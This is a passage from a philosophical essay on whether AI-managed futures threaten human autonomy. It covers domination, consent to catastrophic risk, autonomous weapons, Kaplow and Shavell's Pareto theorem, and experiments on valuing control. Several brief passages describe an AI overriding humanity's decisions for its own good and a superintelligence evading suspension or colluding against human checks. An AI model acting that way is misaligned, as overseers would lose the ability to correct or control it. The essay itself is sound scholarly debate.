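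Luck then tests Sparrow's reasoning by putting God in the place of the AI system. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly AI system, and might never intervene in the world. Nobody could control God, overthrow God or meet God as an equal, so God would dominate everyone. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should want God not to exist, which many people, including some atheists, would find hard to accept. Luck makes the same argument about an alien civilisation that could interfere with humanity whenever it liked but was good enough to do so only when it was right. He finds something suspect in hoping that no such civilisation exists.

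These analogies leave most of Sparrow's argument intact. Luck accepts that a friendly AI system would dominate people and that domination reduces their freedom, but he rejects the assumption that people should always want to be free of domination. He describes two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one, the AI system cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the system can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, though the system in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when that is right. He compares this to parents, who should dominate their children as little as they can but need some power of this kind to raise them.

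The example doesn't give Luck enough support for the arranged future. People already accept the use of force to prevent massacres, so the example may justify a system that can prevent massacres, but it doesn't justify one that also chooses careers and spouses. Luck partly agrees, since he thinks it would be wrong to interfere with a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. As he says, children also differ from adults because they can't look after themselves.

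Luck's analogies also concern whether we should be glad that something exists, whereas a developer must decide whether it may create a master for eight billion people. Someone could be glad that a benevolent alien civilisation exists and still think that no company may invite it to take charge of the Earth without asking anyone. The constraint therefore survives Luck's reply, although the claim that domination always makes a future undesirable does not. Sparrow already allows that spectacular benefits might outweigh domination, so the two views are closer than they seem. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI system would interfere only when it should.

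### What it takes to be dominated

Sparrow's standard for freedom is stricter than Pettit's own. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove, replace or misrepresent one of a person's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions has the power to interfere with her speech, so he dominates her in this respect even if he lets her say whatever she likes.

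But Pettit thinks a free person needs adequate rather than perfect security against interference. It must be equal to everyone else's and cover the choices that matter most in her society, such as managing her own affairs and deciding where to live. Security is adequate if other people's power gives her no good reason to fear or defer to them. The law provides much of this security, but social norms and the prospect of ostracism can also restrain the powerful.

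By this standard, an AI assistant does not necessarily dominate its user if she can switch it off, move to a competitor, and sue the company that made it. The relaxed standard is much harder for a superintelligence to meet. Ostracism restrains rich people because they care what others think and need others' cooperation. A superintelligent system might care what people think if its developers made it to, but if it stopped caring, people would have no other way to restrain it.

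Pettit also holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, although whoever dominates them must know of the power to interfere. On this view, the residents of the town whose AI system secretly replaces its vote results are unfree even if they never find out and their lives go no worse.

If a dominator must know its own power, it is unclear whether software can dominate anyone. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot, because they have no will. A claimant whose benefits depend on a tired official's mood might become freer if an algorithm applied the rules instead. Sparks and Jayaram accept, however, that a bank's lending algorithm could transmit the will of the people who made it. Hamilton thinks that advertising and social media algorithms already give companies this kind of unaccountable power over their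 users. With these present systems, the dominator is usually a company, and governments know how to make companies answerable. The argument that software has no will is much weaker for a system that pursues its own goals and understands what it could do to people.

Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, thinks that the basic wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On his account, both parties must be individual human beings, so it seems that an AI system could not subordinate anyone, though its owners could. If a future were arranged so that nobody owned the system, it would rule everyone and no person would rank above any other. This would remove the objection only if people mind having a human superior but not having a master of another kind.

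Rost (2026) asks in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* whether legal limits could make a superintelligent authority acceptable. The imagined system has a narrow mandate, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend it and must renew its authority at regular intervals. The arrangement resembles an independent central bank, whose staff are unelected and know more about monetary policy than most politicians do. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question and replace the bank's leaders, and change its mandate.

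Rost argues that these checks would all fail if the authority were vastly more capable than its overseers. Explanations would be useless to legislators who could not follow them, and a power to suspend the system would not constrain it if it could evade suspension. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans want to reform its rules, but new rules would not remove the gap in ability that would give this authority its power.

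Critics could say that Rost's result was inevitable, because a ruler that is by definition beyond human understanding will fail any test drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the test isn't rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results on it. This reply is incomplete, because the result for superintelligence still depends on assuming that people could not check it. They might be able to with help from other AI systems, and Rost suggests that several systems with different goals could restrain one another. Citizens already depend on courts and parliaments to restrain armies that no citizen could defeat alone. But people are part of those institutions, whereas they would have to trust the AI systems not to collude.

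### Machines that decide to kill

Dignity has been most prominent in AI policy in the debate about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Suppose an army is about to attack a town. Its soldiers would kill 100 civilians by mistake, while autonomous drones would kill 60 and take the town just as quickly. A welfarist would use the drones unless they had harmful effects elsewhere. Some opponents hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if fewer people would die.

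They reason that when a soldier decides to shoot, a human being has at least judged that this person may be killed. The soldier could have shown mercy and will have to live with the decision. An autonomous drone matches sensor readings to a profile, so its target can die without anyone having considered him as a person. On this view, the army has treated him as an object, which violates his dignity. This objection would remain even if the drones were perfectly accurate and lawmakers settled who was liable for mistakes. It doesn't apply to a system that only shoots down missiles.

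One difficulty is that much ordinary warfare fails the same test. An artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away never considers the people it kills, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Opponents can accept this and condemn landmines too, but then their objection isn't specifically about AI. A commander also decides where to send the drones and what they may attack, so one could say that a human has made the decision. This is plausible for a drone sent to destroy one tank, but much less so for one that patrols a city for a week with a description of the enemy.

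A harder objection to answer is that 40 more civilians would die if the army used soldiers. They have dignity too, and it would be little comfort to them that a human had made the fatal mistake. Before the attack, no resident knows who will die, and each has a 40% lower risk of death if the army uses drones. If asked, they would probably all choose the drones. Defenders can reply that respecting a constraint often means that more people die, as in the surgeon's case. But the surgeon's victim would object to being killed, whereas the residents, whose dignity is at stake here, would probably prefer the drones. Defenders could insist that an army has no right to make this choice for the residents, but then they would be appealing to consent.

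Another problem is that a future system might assess a target's circumstances more carefully than a frightened young soldier could. Opponents could then no longer say that it merely matches data to a profile. They would have to argue that only a fellow human may judge whether a person dies, perhaps because a machine has no life of its own to lose and nobody can punish it. That claim is harder to defend than the complaint about crude targeting, and it would also rule out machines that were more merciful than soldiers.

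Some courts already distinguish between advising and deciding. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations and did not let the score determine the sentence. One could support this rule out of respect for defendants' dignity, or because the program was no better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. Better software would remove the second reason.

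Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and their conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. A group of government experts will instead work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

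Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording was weakened late in the talks. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 on the last morning delegates had changed it to "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The main legal dispute was whether the existing laws of war are enough, so the deadlock is weak evidence of what governments think of the dignity argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. People can support that demand because they think machines violate dignity or because they expect machines to make mistakes.

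### Consent to a risk that others create

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees launches an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, and nearly all the people at risk had no say in the decision. According to the consent argument, the company may not do this even if each person can expect to gain more than they lose. Similarly, a chemist who handles explosives in an apartment building to make medicine for the other residents should ask them first, even if they would be better off on average.

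Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition would last until there was both a broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text lists losses of freedom, dignity and control among the dangers, alongside extinction. The statement had more than 133,000 signatures by April 2026, according to Rost.

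A welfarist could easily accept the demand for safety. The demand for public buy-in goes further, because a system the public did not want would stay prohibited even if every scientist considered it safe. Both conditions must hold, so the public could not authorise an unsafe system either. Not every signatory emphasises public buy-in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

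The institute also released a poll of Americans, in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figures do not support that, because someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first under proper rules. The poll also covers only Americans, who are about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

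Campaigners have extended the demand since then. The declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the call for public buy-in, describes human control as non-negotiable, and holds that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. These principles could conflict if a well-informed public voted to hand over control permanently. The vote would have no force if control is non-negotiable, much as a person cannot sell himself into slavery, but it would make the handover permissible if consent is what matters. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which objects to Anthropic's race to build superintelligence, accuses the company of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". Those who make the consent argument would object even if the company were right about the greater good.

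Unanimous consent is impossible, which is why Haggstrom asks only for a solid majority. Giving every person a veto would also ban air travel, because planes occasionally fall on people who never fly. A majority requirement avoids the veto, but if 70% of the world agreed to a launch, 2.4 billion people would still face a risk they had rejected. Supporters can reply that those people at least had an equal vote, which they don't have when a company decides. That is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The company is now at fault for deciding for everyone without the authority to do so, and a legitimate public decision could supply that authority without everyone's consent.

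Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that algorithms which allocate housing, welfare or healthcare exercise public power, and that representative communities must be able to authorise, contest or refuse it. When a risk affects the whole world, no institution has clear authority to collect such a decision from everyone affected. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

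On this view, a claim about what people would agree to can't replace a vote when they are able to answer for themselves. Drivers impose risks on one another without asking, and this seems fair because nearly everyone benefits from the roads. If AI medicine gave most people much longer lives, perhaps they would accept its risks too if they thought it over. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would help her. Doctors presume consent only when a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to answer, and most of the world's adults can answer.

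The other main reply is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. A woman with terminal cancer might die during a pause that nobody asked her about. If developers need her consent to launch, it seems governments should also need it to make her wait.

Defenders of the constraint answer that the cancer kills the patient, and that she has no right to a rescue that endangers everyone else. This answer is reasonable for a company that decides not to build something. It works less well for a government that forces willing developers to stop, because the government is then keeping a treatment from her. Regulators do the same when they withhold an experimental drug, and dying patients often object. But she could take the drug at her own risk, while a superintelligent system would put everyone at risk. She therefore has a strong claim to be counted in the decision, but a weaker claim to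 have the system launched.

Even so, the size of the risk must matter at some point. If a launch had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about eight. It would be deeply wrong to delay that launch until the world gave permission if millions of people would die in the meantime.

### Constraints when the outcome is uncertain

A constraint is easy to apply when people know what will happen, as the surgeon knows that the visitor will die. Developers rarely know whether a system will kill anyone, dominate anyone or do what it was designed to do, so they need to know how likely a violation must be before the constraint forbids deployment.

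If any chance of violating someone's rights is enough to forbid an action, almost everything is forbidden. Nobody could drive, because every driver might kill a pedestrian, and no court could convict anyone, because some defendants are innocent. The rule would also give no guidance on deploying AI, because it would forbid developers from releasing a new chatbot and forbid governments from enforcing a pause, since the enforcement agency might turn into a tyranny.

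The alternative is to forbid an act only if the chance of a violation is above some level, such as 1%. Unlike Bostrom's deployment threshold, this one doesn't change with the size of the benefits. If AI medicine extended life expectancy to 14,000 years instead of 1,400, his now-or-never threshold would rise from 97% to 99.7%, while the constraint would still forbid any launch with a risk of violation above 1%. But defenders of the constraint have to explain why the level should be 1% rather than 0.5% or 2%. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but governments set them by weighing travel time against deaths. If the defenders set their threshold by weighing benefits against violations, they are pluralists.

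What a threshold permits also depends on how people divide up their actions. Suppose a company releases a new system every month, and each release has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release is well below the 1% threshold, but over ten years the total risk is 11%. If the threshold applies to the company's releases taken together, the first ten are permissible and the eleventh is not, even though it is no more dangerous than the others. If ten companies each reached the 1% limit, the total risk would be nearly 10%, so humanity would need a single limit and somebody with the authority to divide it among them.

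One response is to count a violation as extremely bad and multiply its badness by its probability. A 1% chance of dominating everyone would then count a hundredth as much as a certainty of doing so. This approach needs no threshold, and the total risk counted doesn't depend on how a company divides up its releases. But it lets a large enough benefit outweigh the risk, as would a pluralist who gives autonomy very high weight.

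Another option is to interpret the constraint as forbidding carelessness. A driver who maintains her brakes and keeps to the speed limit has wronged nobody if a tyre bursts and she hits a pedestrian. Similarly, a developer might be permitted to impose a small risk after taking every reasonable precaution. This fits ordinary moral judgements better than a fixed percentage does. It still requires some weighing, because whether a precaution is reasonable depends on how burdensome it is and how much risk it removes. And if a company took every available precaution but still faced a 10% risk of catastrophe, care alone would not make the launch acceptable.

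The constraint against domination is affected differently because holding unchecked power already violates it. A system that is certain to have such power is therefore certain to violate the constraint, however unlikely it is to misuse that power. But developers may not know whether a system will become that powerful. Sparrow thinks humanity should reconsider AI research if there is "a risk" that it will produce a superintelligence, but he doesn't specify how large a risk. If the slightest chance were enough, people would have had to reconsider almost any computer science research since the field began. If the risk has to be substantial, he also needs a threshold.

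## Whether counting more than welfare can leave everyone worse off

When pluralists or defenders of constraints turn down a deployment that would raise total welfare, usually some people would have gained from it and others would have lost. Welfarists raise a harder case, in which everyone would have gained. Refusing the deployment then violates the Pareto principle, that what is better for everyone is better. Few people set out to reject this principle, but the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that anyone who gives weight to something besides individual welfare must sometimes violate it, provided that their method of ranking outcomes is continuous. Roughly, this means that a tiny change in how much people consume makes only a tiny difference to how good the evaluator thinks the outcome is.

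### The theorem and its proof

Let $V$ be the score an evaluator gives to a complete description of the world, with higher scores for better outcomes.

1. If $V$ depends on something besides welfare, there must be two outcomes, $F$ and $U$, in which each person has the same welfare but $V(F) > V(U)$. If there were no such pair, anyone who knew people's welfare could work out the ranking without knowing anything else, and the evaluator would be a welfarist.
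2. Give everyone in $U$ a little more of some good that makes people better off, such as $\varepsilon$ dollars each. Everyone is now better off than in $U$, and therefore better off than in $F$.
3. By continuity, a small enough $\varepsilon$ raises the score of $U$ by less than the gap between $F$ and $U$. The improved version of $U$ still scores below $F$.
4. The evaluator therefore ranks $F$ above an outcome in which everyone is better off.

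Kaplow and Shavell's *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000) illustrates this with accident law. Under a fair regime, people who injure others compensate them. Under an unfair one, injurers pay fines of the same size and social insurance compensates the victims. Everyone is equally well off under both regimes, except that the unfair one is slightly cheaper to run and saves each person a penny. Anyone who thinks that compensation by the wrongdoer matters in itself, and by more than a penny, will choose the fair regime even though it leaves everyone worse off.

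The same thing happens with autonomy. Suppose an evaluator uses the additive function $V = \bar{w} + \lambda A$, where $\bar{w}$ is average welfare, $A$ is autonomy and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Under self-government everyone has a welfare of 100 and autonomy is 10, for a score of 105. Under the management of a benevolent AI system everyone has a welfare of 101 and autonomy is 2, for a score of 102. The evaluator prefers self-government, although every person would be better off under AI management. She can't defend this by saying that people would hate being managed, because the welfare figure of 101 already includes that effect.

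A smaller weight doesn't avoid the problem. With a $\lambda$ of 0.01 she would accept AI management at a welfare of 101, but she would still refuse it at 100.05. The weight does control how much everyone can lose. At 0.5 she switches once welfare under management passes 104, so her concern for autonomy never lowers anyone's welfare by more than 4 units. An evaluator who gives autonomy lexical priority has no such limit, and would keep self-government even if management offered everyone a welfare of 1,000.

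A loss of one unit in a hundred is not trivial either. If welfare is proportional to the years people have left, and the average person has 40, the difference between 100 and 101 units is about five months of life per person.

### Absurdity or restatement

Kaplow and Shavell think the result is damaging because people who appeal to fairness usually care about those who might be treated unfairly, and in these cases those people end up worse off. The evaluator in the example has to explain to each resident why that resident should live five months less, and can't say that somebody else needs the five months more, because nobody gets them.

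A pluralist can answer that the theorem only states what her view implies. She thinks self-government is more than slightly better than AI management that produces equal welfare, so she still prefers it when AI management produces slightly more welfare. That preference is absurd only if it is absurd to give autonomy any value beyond welfare, and the proof gives no reason to think it is.

This answer seems right as far as it goes, but the proof still rules out believing both that autonomy matters a great deal in itself and that nobody should ever make everyone worse off for its sake. Many people probably believe both before they see the proof.

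The pluralist might add that the conflict will never come up, because any large deployment leaves somebody worse off, even if only the politicians it replaces. One of Kaplow and Shavell's arguments starts from such a case. Suppose self-government gives two people a welfare of 100 each, while AI management gives one of them 108 and the other 96. The evaluator scores self-government at 105 and management at 103, and the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two because one person would lose. Now suppose the system also transfers 6 units from the first person to the second, so that both have 102. Average welfare and autonomy haven't changed, so management still scores 103 and the evaluator still refuses it, though both people would gain. Kaplow and Shavell admit that a rigorous version needs stronger assumptions than their main proof. The example assumes, for instance, that transfers waste nothing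 and don't affect autonomy. Where such assumptions roughly hold, an ordinary sacrifice of welfare for autonomy has a close alternative that would make everyone better off.

### Claims that people can waive

The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, accepts the proof but rejects its continuity assumption. He gives everyone a claim to the fairest option, which they can waive only together, so another option ranks above it only if everyone prefers that option. If self-government is the fairest option, it ranks above AI management when both give everyone a welfare of 100, but below it when AI management gives everyone 100.001. The theorem doesn't apply because this small change in welfare makes the score jump, which violates continuity.

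Kaplow and Shavell reply that a value outweighed by a billionth of a cent per person has no real weight. Even an evaluator who thought a trillion units of fairness were worth one unit of cost would satisfy continuity, and the theorem would apply to her.

Chang (2000) replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that such tiny gains override fairness only if everyone shares in them. When even one person would lose, fairness can outweigh any amount of welfare. So the objection that a non-welfare value has no real weight holds against someone who uses autonomy only to break exact ties in welfare, but not against Chang.

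Chang's rule has the opposite fault, because it can let one person's tiny loss block a large gain for everyone else. Suppose AI management would raise the welfare of 999,999 people from 100 to 200 and lower one person's from 100 to 99.9. If everyone has a claim to self-government, that person can block the change. If her welfare rose to 100.1 instead, she would have no such objection. Kaplow and Shavell describe a similar case in which Bill, a very rich man, could keep the rest of society near starvation because relieving it would cost him a cent and slightly infringe one of his rights. Chang answers that no reasonable theory would make mass starvation the fair starting point. That resolves Bill's case, but an evaluator then has to weigh welfare against autonomy just to decide what people have a claim to, and the theorem was supposed to be about how to do that weighing.

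One argument for the jump is that consent works this way. A surgeon may take a kidney from a donor who is barely willing but not from one who is barely unwilling, though the two feel almost the same. This is a good reason for a sharp line in what people may do to one another, but a weaker one for a sharp line in how good outcomes are. A resident also hasn't agreed to AI management just because they would be better off under it.

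Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment also titled *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, raise a different objection, about what welfarism means. Suppose that, because of their different constitutional histories, one country ranks policies by total welfare and another by the welfare of its worst-off citizens. Each ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, yet something besides welfare explains why the rankings differ. Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions to rule this out. In a reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but call the point irrelevant, because people who care about fairness want it to affect decisions within their own society. They are surely right about autonomy, since someone who prefers self-government to equally good AI management is comparing two futures for the same people.

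### Sen's liberal paradox

Three decades before Kaplow and Shavell, Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) described a conflict between unanimous preference and even very modest personal rights. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude doesn't want to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to.

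| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he wants to read it, so Lewd reading it is better. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, and he doesn't want to read it, so nobody reading it is better. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others, so none is best.

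Sen's result requires only two people who each have the final say over one personal matter, and a rule that must work whatever people prefer. A single place on a trial in which an AI system runs the participant's life could replace the book in Sen's example. A man who despises the trial might take the place to spare his neighbour, while the neighbour, who wants the place, would be even happier if the man had to take it.

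Both results show a conflict between the Pareto principle and another value, but they differ in most other ways. Sen's evaluator uses only people's rankings and needs neither a measure of welfare nor continuity. His conflict arises only if people have meddlesome preferences, whereas Kaplow and Shavell's can arise among people who take no interest in one another. Sen's evaluator can't find a best outcome, while theirs ranks outcomes consistently but sometimes ranks one outcome above another that is better for everyone. Sen concludes that the Pareto principle can't hold universally, while Kaplow and Shavell conclude that no value besides welfare should count.

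The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed to dissolve Sen's conflict by letting people trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would get an outcome they prefer to the one in which each exercises his right. Chang, who models his own theory on this, thinks it is hardly liberal to stop them. Sen objects that Lewd couldn't check whether Prude had really read the book, and that the two might decline to trade because they believe in minding their own business. Chang replies that the trouble with checking is practical and doesn't affect which outcome is better. (Robert Nozick took another way out, close to the view of autonomy as a constraint. On his view, rights don't rank outcomes at all. People exercise them first, and society chooses among whatever is left.)

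To allow such trades, though, Chang has to give up independence, the requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on which others are available. Suppose the book exists only in a language that Lewd can't read. Then he has nothing to trade, and because of Prude's right, nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd finds a dictionary, he can threaten to read the book, and Prude will offer to read it instead. The ranking of those two outcomes then reverses because Lewd could read the book, even though he won't. Kaplow and Shavell find this dependence absurd. Chang thinks it is part of respecting rights, since people can't sensibly decide whether to waive a right without knowing what will happen otherwise.

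Chang's answer makes sense for bargains, because what a tenant will settle for depends on what the landlord could do instead. It makes less sense for judging how good a future is, because an evaluator comparing self-government with AI management would have to find out whether some third arrangement was technically possible, even if everyone agreed that it would be worse.

An evaluator could also give up independence and keep continuity. Suppose she takes the most self-governed option available as her baseline, adds up everyone's gains and losses from it, and counts losses double. If AI management gives two people welfare of 103 and 98 instead of 100 each, the gain of 3 is smaller than the doubled loss of 4, so she refuses it. If it gives them 101 each, she accepts. She never makes everyone worse off, and autonomy still affects her decisions. But she is indifferent between self-government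 and AI management when both give everyone 100, because her rule protects people from losing welfare when they lose control but gives control no value of its own.

The conflict Sen found has proved hard to remove by redescribing the options. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that it can return even if people are allowed to understand and describe the same events differently.

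### Being better off and getting what one prefers

How disturbing the 100 against 101 example is depends on what the numbers measure. People sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for them. A woman might expect to live longer and more happily under AI management and still vote against it, because she thinks a people should govern itself. If everyone is like her, an evaluator who chooses self-government leaves them all with less welfare but gives them what they want, and it would be strange to accuse the evaluator of disregarding them. Chang makes this point against Sen, arguing that the Pareto principle loses its moral force if the people it is meant to benefit would rather, all things considered, go without the benefit.

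Kaplow and Shavell rule out this escape by defining welfare to cover every taste a person has, including a taste for fairness. On their definition, the woman's figure for AI management must be below 100 because she prefers self-government, so the example no longer describes her society. It applies only if every person prefers AI management after counting their principles as well as their interests. Chang notes that a single person who always sides with the evaluator is enough to prevent this. Among eight billion people there would almost certainly be one, but that person would have to refuse AI management however good the offer. Someone who minds it but would accept it in return for a much longer life would not be enough.

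There are two Pareto principles, one about welfare and one about considered preferences. An evaluator who violates the welfare principle may only be respecting people's wishes, which is easy to defend. If she violates the preference principle, she overrules what everyone prefers on reflection.

Another reply is to limit the principle to preferences that people formed freely. If assistants had worn down everyone's wish for independence, as Ruth's did, unanimous support for AI management would show little. This restriction is sensible and would disqualify many of the unanimous verdicts that an advanced AI system might produce, but the theorem still holds. Kaplow and Shavell can count only freely formed preferences and repeat the same four steps, and an evaluator who gives autonomy any further weight will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference that everyone formed freely.

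The restriction could also threaten autonomy. Economists sometimes distinguish the preferences people reveal in their choices from the "true" preferences they would have without mistaken beliefs. Chang observes that if the Pareto principle applies to true preferences, it could in theory justify forcing people into a trade they refuse. A capable AI system might well claim to know its users' true preferences better than they do.

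### What would settle it

Some pluralists will accept that an outcome can be better even though it is worse for everyone. To make this plausible, they need a case in which most people would agree. Kaplow and Shavell's own example of punishment is a candidate. Suppose two countries have equal welfare, but courts in one punish the guilty and courts in the other punish the same number of people picked at random. If everyone in the second country were made a penny better off, it would still seem the worse country. But this is partly because we assume that its citizens would be appalled if they knew. If we stipulate that they know everything, have thought it over, and all prefer their system, it is much less clear what is wrong with the system, or whether we have really imagined such a country.

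Kaplow and Shavell concede that logic alone can't establish a normative conclusion. To win the argument, welfarists would have to show that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The Pareto principle doesn't imply this, since Chang's ranking satisfies the principle without being welfarist.

Welfarists must also accept unwelcome conclusions. Since they consider the self-governed and arranged futures equally good, they must say that an extra billionth of a cent for each person would make the arranged one better. If they measure welfare by preferences of every kind, they must also agree that it is better if Prude reads the book because two people want to interfere with each other.

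Pluralists who keep both continuity and independence have to give up the Pareto principle for welfare. How much more they give up depends on whether they would allow AI management if everyone on Earth, well informed and free of manipulation, preferred it even after taking their own principles into account. A pluralist who would allow it can treat her autonomy weight as an estimate of how much people care about self-government beyond its effect on their own lives. She will choose a welfare level of 100 over 101 when people want her to, and she can revise the weight as she learns what they want. A pluralist who would still refuse has to be willing to overrule everyone, and she needs an autonomy weight that stays above zero whatever the evidence about people's wishes.

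## Whether people value control for its own sake

Pluralists who weight autonomy according to people's considered wishes need to know how much people want control over their own lives. So do desire theorists, who think autonomy benefits people only if they want it. If hardly anyone would give up a week's pay to keep making their own decisions, both groups should give autonomy little weight.

Whether people value control for its own sake matters less to list theorists, and to pluralists who would overrule even a unanimous wish to give it up. They think autonomy matters whether or not people want it, so if everyone were eager to hand over their decisions, they might worry about the people rather than doubt the theory. But they also rely on the intuition that a self-governed life is better, and that intuition is weaker evidence if few people share it or if it comes from a bias.

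People often keep decisions they could delegate, but it is hard to find out why. A shop owner who does her own accounts may enjoy being in charge, or she may think an accountant would make mistakes. Only the first reason is a wish for control for its own sake, so researchers have to separate it from what people expect to happen if they delegate.

### Paying to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had students in Zurich play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost more. She could keep this right or pass it to the other player, the agent, and she stated the minimum effort he would have to make for her to pass it on. If she said 60, she should have been indifferent between keeping the right and passing it on when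 his effort was exactly 60.

Each of those two options amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payments to both players. Later, the experimenters offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and measured how much money each was worth to her. If she cared only about the payments, the two should have been worth the same. On average, the lottery that came from delegating was worth about 17% more, so principals had been turning down better prospects to keep the decision. Neither dislike of risk nor concern for the agent can explain this, because both would also affect the lotteries' value when no decision was attached. A large majority of principals valued the decision right beyond what it earned them.

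*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler method, asking people what they expected before offering them a choice. Participants looked briefly at a set of quiz questions, some assigned to them and others to a partner, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then chose between pairs of bets, where one bet paid $20 if the participant got a certain question right and the other paid $20 if the partner got a different one right. Someone who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner a 60% chance, and still bet on herself, gave up $2 of expected earnings.

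Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices. If they had wanted only money, they would have done so in 56.4%, given their own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the estimates already include it. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to be paid for their own answer.

People varied widely around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, with 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) estimated how much control was worth to each of the 69 people who traded it against money consistently. By their more cautious method, 45 would pay nothing either way, 18 would pay an average of about $3 to keep control, and six would pay to be rid of it. The 8% figure therefore comes from about a quarter of the group. Many of those who would pay nothing still slightly preferred control,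 since 19 of the 26 who faced an exact tie always bet on themselves.

Participants may have been avoiding a gamble on a stranger they knew little about, rather than paying for control. To check, the experimenters told some of them how well their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the partner's question correctly. Across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4, but the average individual price for control rose from 4.1 points to 7.7. Owens and colleagues attribute the fall to a few people who kept betting on their partners. Only 26 people received the extra information, so the question remains open.

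*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, a 2020 experimental study, distinguishes three possible motives for valuing control for its own sake: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance (wanting one's results to depend on oneself). Participants in both France and Japan placed significant value on having control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country.

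This fits the quiz experiment, in which nobody decides anything for anybody else and people still pay to have their own answers count. They are paying for something closer to agency than to autonomy. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that people value non-domination. But a laboratory partner who can cost someone $20 has far less power than a master, and people might pay much more to escape a master.

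The experiments also do not show that control has value beyond welfare. In them, valuing control "for its own sake" means valuing it apart from the money. A participant may bet on herself because she enjoys it more, in which case her premium measures part of her welfare rather than the separate weight $\lambda$.

### The experience machine in reverse

In the Zurich game, the principal began with the right to decide, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Research on why most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine shows how much a starting point can matter.

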